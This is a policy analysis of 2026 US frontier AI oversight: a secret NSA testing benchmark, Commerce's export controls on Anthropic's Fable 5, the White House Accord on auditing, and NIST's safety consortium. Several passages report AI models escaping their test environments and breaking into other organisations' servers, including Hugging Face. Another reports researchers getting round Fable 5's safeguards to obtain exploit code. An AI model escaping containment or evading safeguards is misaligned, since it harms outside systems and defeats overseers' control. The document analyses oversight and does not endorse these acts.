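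The administration has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train models for published hacking tests and attackers could try the methods in them. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and the White House had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. The government could publish the participants' names, the length of the review and the protections for companies' secrets without revealing any test questions.

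The White House had still not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There is no official list of participants, but Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to be among them. Anthropic promised on June 30 to give the government expanded early access to its models, and OpenAI said the same month that it was working with the administration on the framework. Both statements came before the framework's final text, so they show an intention to cooperate but do not confirm that either company has joined.

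### Which models could escape testing

The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. A developer might decline because participation may expose it to probing questions about its model's design and training data, and because government systems that hold such details for several companies would be a tempting target for hackers. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the intellectual property terms closely before opting in.

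The same firm also gave the best reason to think few developers will stay out. Voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become a standard of care, and companies that decline may face informal pressure and reputational damage as competitors join. With five developers already under agreement with the center, a refusal by another is conspicuous, as Meta found in June. That pressure works on well-known American companies with government customers but would have much less effect on a foreign developer. Ropes & Gray thinks submitting a model to an American intelligence agency could cause such a company trouble at home.

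The framework may not cover some models, even if their developers want to take part. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* describes it as a way to review certain models whose developers do not release their code. If this is right, the framework leaves out open models. Testing before release matters most for these models because, unlike a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

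Models can also do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. El-Mallawany cites the incident in her statement. The order's access period is tied to a planned release, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before the period began. The developer may ask for an assessment during development, but the order leaves the timing to the company.

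### One agency sets the test and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the NSA's benchmark misses an important kind of attack, the NSA will also be the agency that declares the model below the threshold.

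Developers also may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered, because the threshold is secret and the agencies did not have to seek public comment on it. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask and by allowing the agencies to share assessments with them "as appropriate". A company can therefore learn whether its own model is covered without being able to check the reasoning.

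The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers have secure facilities, work on both AI and cybersecurity, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable because the centers already work under defense contracts.

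Those contracts also limit what the proposal can achieve. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the department would be paying the centers to review the work of one of its own agencies. The centers would be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. They could still catch technical errors, which is the federation's main concern, but they would be a less reliable check on an agency that wanted a particular answer.

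The government could select trusted partners without secrecy. The order sets no criteria for choosing them, although early access to the most capable models could give a bank or a security company a real advantage over its competitors. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. This reform would take little effort, and it would let a company that the government had turned down check whether it had met the requirements.

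### The order to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, which included a clause against licensing, the Commerce Department forced one of the most cooperative developers to withdraw its newest models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | Commerce imposes export controls on both models; Anthropic disables them for all users |
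| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organizations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic had taken part in government testing for nearly two years. In the weeks before the launch, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* cites a source who told Axios that the company had completed its testing with the government and received approval to deploy Fable 5. Anthropic's statement mentions the testing but not an approval, and it would be odd for the government to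 give one in a system without preclearance.

Accounts of June 12 differ on whether the government began with a request or an order. The same source said that officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and ordered it to roll back the models, citing a national security threat without giving details. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix a vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Capacity, a trade publication, also reported that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause voluntarily. The letter imposing the controls arrived at 5:21 p.m.

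The letter required a license before any foreign national could access the models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally requires, and the department has often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Commerce invoked in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

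The law firm considered both uses new. Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

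### Whether the danger was real

The dispute began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Sacks said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. By its account, researchers from the government's center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely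 strong.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence. But the company named the models it had compared, so others could check its claim. If Anthropic was right, the government withdrew a very widely used product over a minor flaw. If the flaw was serious, as Sacks said, weeks of testing had failed to prevent the model's release. Either way, taking part in the tests did not assure Anthropic that it could keep its model on the market.

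### How voluntary the cooperation is

The clause against licensing did not help Anthropic because Commerce relied on export control law, which the order did not change. Developers can refuse to sign a testing agreement, but the department that runs the testing center also runs the export control bureau, whose controls are mandatory.

The government asked OpenAI to limit a release but did not order it to. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because of this request, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. OpenAI called this a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. It may well have agreed for that reason, but it had also just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market, so it had reason to doubt that the request was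 optional.

Anthropic made its own promises under more direct pressure. The letter of June 26 that reopened Mythos 5 to some users, which the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes, recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements, and Fable 5 was still unavailable. Four days later Anthropic published four commitments:

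- early access for government testers to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them
- quick notice to the government of significant ways around the safeguards, and participation in a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities
- dedicated teams and a significant allocation of computing power for joint research
- work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry

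Some of these promises continued what the company was already doing, and Anthropic had itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the process, which it wanted Congress to define in law and base on technical facts. Still, it made the promises while negotiating with a government that controlled whether it could sell its main new product. Lutnick announced the outcome in terms an official would use for a licensing decision, saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

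Some evidence points the other way. Meta had still not signed an agreement twelve days after the letter to Anthropic, so a large developer could hold out at least for a while. The controls also lasted less than three weeks, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar abilities.

No published rule explained why Anthropic's models needed controls and other companies' models did not. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. The speculation may be wrong, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a government request cannot rule it out. Companies join the testing program on legally voluntary terms, but "voluntary" poorly describes the choice facing a company whose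 next model the government regards as dangerous.

### The center's independence

The main question in the dispute over Fable 5 was technical, and the Commerce Department's center was well equipped to answer it. But the center's opinion is much less trustworthy if officials who want a particular answer can influence the testers.

*AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News on November 8, 2026, reported that officials at the center, now CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to its headline, the request was raising concerns about independence. The story followed news that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

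CAISI has never been as independent as a court. It is part of a department whose head the president appoints, and in May it had already renegotiated its agreements to suit that department's priorities. A direct line to the White House could also help in an emergency, because several agencies now share responsibility for advanced models and their leaders would need to hear from people who have tested the model in question.

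The informality is harder to defend. With a formal transfer, Congress and the companies would know who supervises the testers and could ask that person to explain decisions. Under an informal arrangement, the Commerce Department is officially responsible, but someone else may be giving instructions. Developers give the center versions of their models with the safeguards removed, and they may hesitate to do so if they cannot tell who will see the results or how officials might use them in a dispute.

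Publishing more of the testing methods would reduce the problem. El-Mallawany cites an August essay in which Jake Taylor, whom she identifies as the center's founding director, calls on the federal government to provide public, standardized testing tools. Some cyber and weapons tests would have to stay secret, but outside researchers could repeat the others on the released model and see whether they got the same result as the government.

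## The 2026 White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves most of the checking to the companies and auditors they hire, whereas government experts examine a company's model under the testing agreements. President Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, and the White House lists SpaceX as the signer.

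Over the summer, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments and, in several cases, entered other organizations' computer systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the Accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet".

The accord's text fills one page, and the signatures are on another. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the terms in detail, also calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits", much like those large companies use for their accounts. Staff run the controls, an internal team checks them, an outside firm checks them again, and a committee of directors receives the reports.

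### Controls on what models do

A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

Including training is a strength because the controls then apply from the start, even to a model that the company never sells. The government's access under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, depends on a planned release.

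The text does not define a frontier model or specify how good a control must be to count as robust. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold back its release. Companies must fix problems promptly, but they could keep selling a model in the meantime.

The wording does not quite fit the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. The text mentions training and deployment but does not mention testing separately. Most people would probably count internal tests as part of one or the other, but a company could read the text narrowly to exclude them.

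"Unintended" is also hard to apply because developers tell models to attack practice targets to learn how dangerous the models are. Whether a model's actions in such a test were unintended depends on the limits the developer set. If the developer wrote those limits down before the test, an auditor can compare them with what the model did. Otherwise, the developer can decide after the test what it had intended.

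### The internal team

Each company must "empower" a team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems. The Accord does not specify how large the team should be, whom it reports to or whether its members may check controls they built themselves. It also does not give the team a say over when the company releases a model.

That last omission could matter most. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but lacked the power to make executives act. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had pointed to the same weakness in July.

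A company could therefore comply with this part of the Accord by giving an existing safety team a new title, without changing who makes decisions. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had previously committed to them.

### The outside auditor

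The third layer adds the most to companies' earlier promises to the White House. Each company must work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.

The Accord does not define who is qualified to conduct assessments, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigor. She gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report. If the firm also helped design the controls, it is partly assessing its own work. If the main risks fell outside the scope, customers might still take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

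Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit from rules that favored accredited firms, but her description of the gap is accurate. Another professional auditor similarly argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Without minimum rules, an auditor that asks for less evidence can charge less and report sooner, and is less likely to find anything embarrassing.

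The Accord adds to the uncertainty by letting a company use either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", which are different professions. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to check an organization's procedures and records. An auditor might confirm that staff review every alert without realizing that the alerts miss a whole type of attack, and an evaluator might discover the attack but never learn that nobody reads the alerts. Desai thinks an assessment needs both kinds of expertise.

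She cites a new service that combines them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, pair SOC 2, a common examination of a company's data controls, with quarterly technical tests. Testing every quarter is useful because a model can change a lot between annual audits.

The phrase "operating as intended" creates a deeper problem. A developer might require its staff to review, within 30 days, any alert about a model contacting outside servers. An auditor who samples the alerts and finds that staff reviewed all of them in time would report that the control works, even though the model could have spent four weeks inside someone else's network. The Accord does not clearly require the auditor to assess whether 30 days was a sensible limit.

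This supports the objection by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord borrows the structure of financial auditing but lacks two of its safeguards. Accountants judge a company's books against rules that the company did not write. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, federal law has also barred accounting firms from designing a listed company's financial information systems while auditing its accounts.

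Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. She also wants each audit report to state what the auditor examined and what it left out. The six companies could agree on all this without waiting for Congress. She warns, though, that audits should not become too expensive for smaller developers.

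### The board committee

Finally, each company must designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

This lets directors learn of problems without relying on the chief executive. If managers dismiss a safety team's warning or an auditor's finding, the directors can still hear about it and demand an explanation. This layer does more than any of the others to address what reportedly went wrong at OpenAI.

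How well the Accord works will depend on the companies' directors. It does not define their independence, require them to know anything about AI or give them explicit power to stop a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so directors who oppose him risk losing their seats. Directors also answer mainly to their company and its shareholders, who do not bear most of the losses if a model harms outsiders.

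According to the signed text, the four layers will give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, but none of them requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports its findings to the directors, and a customer who wants to know them has to ask the company.

### Reactions to the pact

Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. This sounded to Basu like a declaration that the job was done.

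Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slower development among the signers, called the pact only "a start". He told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted the text, also called it a start but presented it as something the whole industry could agree on. That helps explain why the terms are so broad. Amodei wants companies to slow down and Sacks was satisfied with self-regulation, but both could support a page that did not mention the pace of development.

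The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Chief executive Sam Altman said on television that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The Accord would not have required that decision, although its auditors and directors might in future produce the evidence for a similar one.

Outside experts disagreed about whether companies should police themselves. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the pact balanced room for innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He said it was crucial to ensure that the companies' intentions matched the public interest, and warned that incidents like that summer's would have greater consequences as models improved.

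An outside auditor partly answers Jia, because a good audit reduces the need to trust a company's intentions. But the answer is weak as long as the company can pick a lenient auditor.

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in "race dynamics" would reduce the harm. Even with excellent auditors, a company that delays its model because of a serious fault loses ground to competitors that do not delay theirs. The Accord produces better information about risks but does not change that incentive.

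Think tanks also differed, though less than their politics would suggest. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the Accord needed binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favorable. His *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

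### Microsoft, Amazon and the Paris Call

Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the Accord, but that neither company signed it. Two of the largest American cloud providers, which also develop their own models, have therefore not promised under the Accord to hire an auditor or set up a board committee.

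Microsoft does not seem to object to safety pledges in general. It had agreed to government testing in May, and on November 9 it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration promoted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. Six countries and ten companies joined, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Several of the main American participants in AI policy signed one pact but not the other:

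| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| US government | Signed by Trump | Did not sign |

The Paris Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company can decide that a particular model does not need it. The Accord has no such exception for its auditors. But signers of the Paris Call promise to share alerts about serious incidents, whereas the Accord's four layers keep information about a company's problems inside the company. An alert from one developer could have helped the others this summer, when several had similar failures within weeks.

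Anthropic and OpenAI have made both kinds of promise. Neither pact set common limits on risk, and neither had deadlines when the companies signed it.

### The task force

Trump said at the signing that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that after consulting industry he would name someone to oversee the agreement. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force later got the job of working out dates with the companies.

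Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump appointed in 2025 to senior posts in defense research, the federal workforce and consumer protection, respectively. They and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, met the six companies on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Clayton's position suggests that the administration sees advanced AI largely as a security matter, as it did in Order 14409.

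The task force can ask a company why it missed a deadline, but the Accord gives it no power to impose penalties. The task force's term is also only 120 days, which would end in early April 2027 even if counted from the December meeting. Unless the administration extends the term, the task force could disband before any auditor has finished.

### The dates agreed on December 3

The White House published the companies' new commitments that evening. They include at least one task, with a date, for each of the four layers.

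| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether an existing team counts, and what it can stop |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Qualifications, scope and a date for finishing |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline may run |
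| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether all six companies must meet the same minimum |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What the directors must do if the company has fallen short |

Dates make the Accord much easier to check. In September, nobody could have said that a company was late. On January 1, a journalist can check whether a company has hired an auditor by asking for the auditor's name.

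The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, let the work run for two years and still meet every deadline. An audit of a large developer would reasonably take months, so it was reasonable for the companies not to promise results by January, but they could have promised a date for the first report.

The order of the deadlines also creates a difficulty, because companies must hire their auditors up to a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor who starts in December may have to agree on the scope of the work before knowing what standards to apply. A careful contract could allow for this, and an early start might help if the auditor points out weak standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when assessing them.

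Many of the directors' committees will probably review compliance without a finished audit, because an auditor hired on the last day of December would have only 31 days before the end of January. The committees would then have to rely mainly on the company's own staff, which the outside auditor was supposed to change. The meeting may not happen at all, because each company only "will aim to" hold it, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

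The description of the auditor's role changed between September and December. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls, while the later statement mentions an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous and an assessment may happen once a year, so the new wording could mean auditors must do more. It may equally be loose drafting in a short statement. The auditors' contracts would show which reading is correct, but the companies have not promised to publish them.

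Only the roadmap has to be public, because companies must "announce" it. That makes it the first useful test of how seriously each signer takes the Accord. A strong roadmap would name the controls, give a date for each and explain how an outsider could tell that a control was working, rather than just repeat the September text with dates added.

### Compared with the 2023 commitments

The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments but more precise about who checks compliance. Its four layers contain no specific promise on self-replication, discrimination, model weights, watermarks or public reports, all of which the earlier pledge covered. The Accord does assign a team, an auditor and a group of directors to check that a company has kept its commitments, whereas the 2023 pledge did not specify who inside the company would do this.

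The Accord is just as vague about results as the 2023 pledge. Its "robust" controls are no easier to measure than the pledge's "prioritized" research, and it repeats the pledge's most serious omission by not tying dangerous findings to decisions about release. The December deadlines made only the organizational promises more precise.

The July 2023 commitments covered only models stronger than those already available, a limit that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out at the time. The Accord drops that limit, so a developer can't exempt a new model by arguing that it only equals a rival's. The developer can still dispute whether the model is at the frontier.

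All six signers have the same duties, although Wang and colleagues had recommended tailoring pledges to each company's role. This is less of a problem than it was with the earlier pledge, when some signers sold products that had little to do with some of the promises. Any company that develops advanced models can appoint a safety team and hire an auditor. But Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and the Accord doesn't address what a chip supplier might do about dangerous models that its customers train. SpaceX's directors oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI.

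Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* predicted that the testing and reporting companies promised in 2023 would generate extensive documentation that regulators could use as evidence. Some of that material existed, so Wang and colleagues could later score the companies, but they could not verify it. Under the Accord, an auditor can verify what companies report, but the public may never see the result.

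Each auditor could publish a short statement giving the scope of the audit, the methods, the main weaknesses and whether the company had fixed them, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. Companies already publish the opinions of their financial auditors, so the practice would be familiar. The six signers could add these statements to their roadmaps in December.

Neither pledge includes a penalty. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", which in practice means that a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Embarrassment is less likely when the reports are private, because violations are harder to discover.

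The Federal Trade Commission could still treat a false public promise as deceptive, as it could in 2023. The December commitments would give it a more specific promise, because a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would have little room to argue about what it meant. The signers have also said that the Accord should give customers confidence, which could help the commission show that the promise mattered to buyers. Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, became the commission's chairman in 2025 and knows that power well. But a company could keep the promise as written by hiring an auditor who does very little, and a deception case would then be much harder to bring.

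## The NIST consortium on AI safety

Auditors working under the Accord will need agreed ways to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) to develop such methods. The consortium's members can influence the guidance NIST publishes, which auditors, government buyers and standards bodies may later rely on.

### How an organization joined

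On November 2, 2023, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, NIST invited organizations to join the consortium. According to its Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models was eligible. Applicants sent a letter of interest describing the role they would play, the expertise they would bring, and the products, services or data they would use. NIST warned them to leave out proprietary information because it would not keep the letters confidential. It planned to choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

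Successful applicants then had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) with NIST. If an organization could not legally sign one, NIST could admit it under a separate agreement.

The 2023 notice mentions no membership fee, and PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of a later notice, describes joining as free. NIST expected members to offer expertise in at least one of 17 fields, which ranged from red-teaming and fairness to psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities). It also sought contributions such as models, data, infrastructure and space for visiting researchers.

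More than 600 organizations sent letters applying to join in the 75 days before the deadline of January 15, 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The consortium had just over 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on February 8. By December it had more than 290, still fewer than half the number of applicants. NIST's figures do not separate the organizations it declined from those that lost interest.

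### Who the members are

The launch list from NIST (2024) has 225 entries, and the list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026 has 190. Each has three duplicate entries, mostly for universities that appear under two names or through two research centers. The table counts each organization once and groups it by its main type.

| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed the 2023 commitments | 16 | 15 |
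| Other companies | 101 | 82 |
| Universities | 36 | 41 |
| Nonprofits | 52 | 33 |
| Industry associations | 14 | 14 |
| Public bodies | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **222** | **187** |

Law and consulting firms count as companies here, and state universities count as universities. An association counts as an industry body if its members are mainly businesses or other providers in one sector, as with the Frontier Model Forum. A few members could be classified differently, such as Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health plan that works with for-profit medical groups. Reclassifying them would change the figures by a handful, and companies would still make up about half the membership in both years.

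Nearly all the leading developers joined the consortium at its launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple, which signed the White House commitments five months later. The main exception was xAI, which is now listed as SpaceXAI. All six signers of the Accord are therefore members, directly or through a subsidiary. Stability AI, which makes image generators, is the only signer of the 2023 commitments that has dropped off the member list.

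The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on safety, was also missing at the launch but is now a member. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* called its initial absence interesting.

Nonprofit representation has fallen the most, mainly because few new nonprofits replaced those that left. Half of the nonprofits on the launch list are still members, as are slightly more than half of the companies. The current list has 33 new companies, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks, but only seven new nonprofits. The nonprofits no longer listed include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society, the civil rights group UnidosUS and the AFL-CIO's technology institute.

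The consortium also has fewer members that support openly available models. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, which publish or host such models, were members in 2024 but are not on the 2026 list. NIST gives no reasons for individual departures. Some organizations may have objected to the consortium's new direction, while others may have closed, merged or failed to return a form.

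### Who sets the agenda and approves the text

NIST's 2023 notice gave the consortium nine tasks, many of them drawn from President Biden's executive order on AI, such as writing guidance on red-teaming, building benchmarks for harmful capabilities and developing tools to authenticate digital content. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, published by NIST, lists five areas in which members were working by the end of 2024: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. The meeting, the consortium's first in person, was held at the University of Maryland on December 7, 2024.

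Members contribute research and opinions, and NIST decides what to use and publishes the result under its own name. The notices and the public answers to members' questions do not mention a vote. NIST told applicants in 2023 that it could not guarantee to use everything they submitted. The joining page, which NIST updated in October 2026, says that the consortium's activities may change with the priorities of NIST and the government.

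The consortium does not have the votes and appeals of a consensus standards body, so a large developer cannot assemble a majority to weaken a document, but a civil rights group cannot block one either. Under NIST's public rules, neither has a right to a written answer when NIST rejects its advice.

Ownership of the results depends on who produced them. Under the federal law on CRADAs, a partner can keep title to an invention made solely by its own employees, and normally gives the government a free license to use it. The law also protects trade secrets that partners share. Anyone can use NIST's own guidance for free, including non-members, because work by federal employees has no copyright in the United States. Joining therefore gives companies little exclusive property, but it lets them hear early what NIST is thinking and gives them a chance to change it.

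Outsiders have seen much less of the consortium's work than members have. In 2023 NIST promised that this work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, because NIST's account of the December 2024 meeting names three subjects that members presented. However, the account is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't say who argued for what. Only members receive the full list of current activities.

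### From a member's comment to a NIST draft

NIST's guidelines on the misuse of advanced models cover "dual-use foundation models", the term in Biden's order for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Guidance on such models was one of the consortium's nine tasks, and NIST published a first draft of the guidelines for public comment in the summer of 2024.

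The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) responded in September through the public comment process, although its university belonged to the consortium. Part of its comment addressed which models the guidelines should cover. The order's definition included models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well at dangerous tasks. The center read this definition as covering advanced AI models for biology as well as large language models. This matters because a model trained on genetic or protein data could help someone design a pathogen even if it can't write ordinary text.

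At the December meeting, consortium members presented their findings on chemical and biological misuse. They had studied how to assess a model's capabilities, how to describe the people who might misuse it and the steps they would take, and how to design evaluations.

NIST then issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025, adding one appendix on chemical and biological risks and another on cyberattacks.

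That sequence fits the idea that members influenced the text, but the appendices might have appeared without their help. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum had instructed the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of these models, and NIST cites that instruction in the draft. A reader would need the working group's papers, or a table showing how NIST dealt with each suggestion, to tell whether members influenced the text.

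The case also raises doubts about how much membership is worth. The Johns Hopkins center could make a detailed technical argument without the consortium. Its comment is public, while the members' presentations are known only from a short summary.

NIST still asks for public comment on this kind of work. On November 24, 2026, it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* as a first public draft, with comments due by February 22. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance how much further a novice with a model gets on a laboratory task than a similar novice without one. "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI.

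### The rewritten agreement of 2025

NIST sent members a revised agreement in early March 2025, six weeks after President Trump rescinded Biden's order. In it, NIST dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias." It also removed the tasks of developing tools to trace where content came from and to label synthetic content. WIRED reported the changes, and EMEA Tribune reprinted the story as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

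Some later accounts made the change sound more drastic. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, whereas WIRED described a contract that no longer listed them as skills. A member could presumably still study fairness in its own laboratory, but NIST was no longer asking for help with it.

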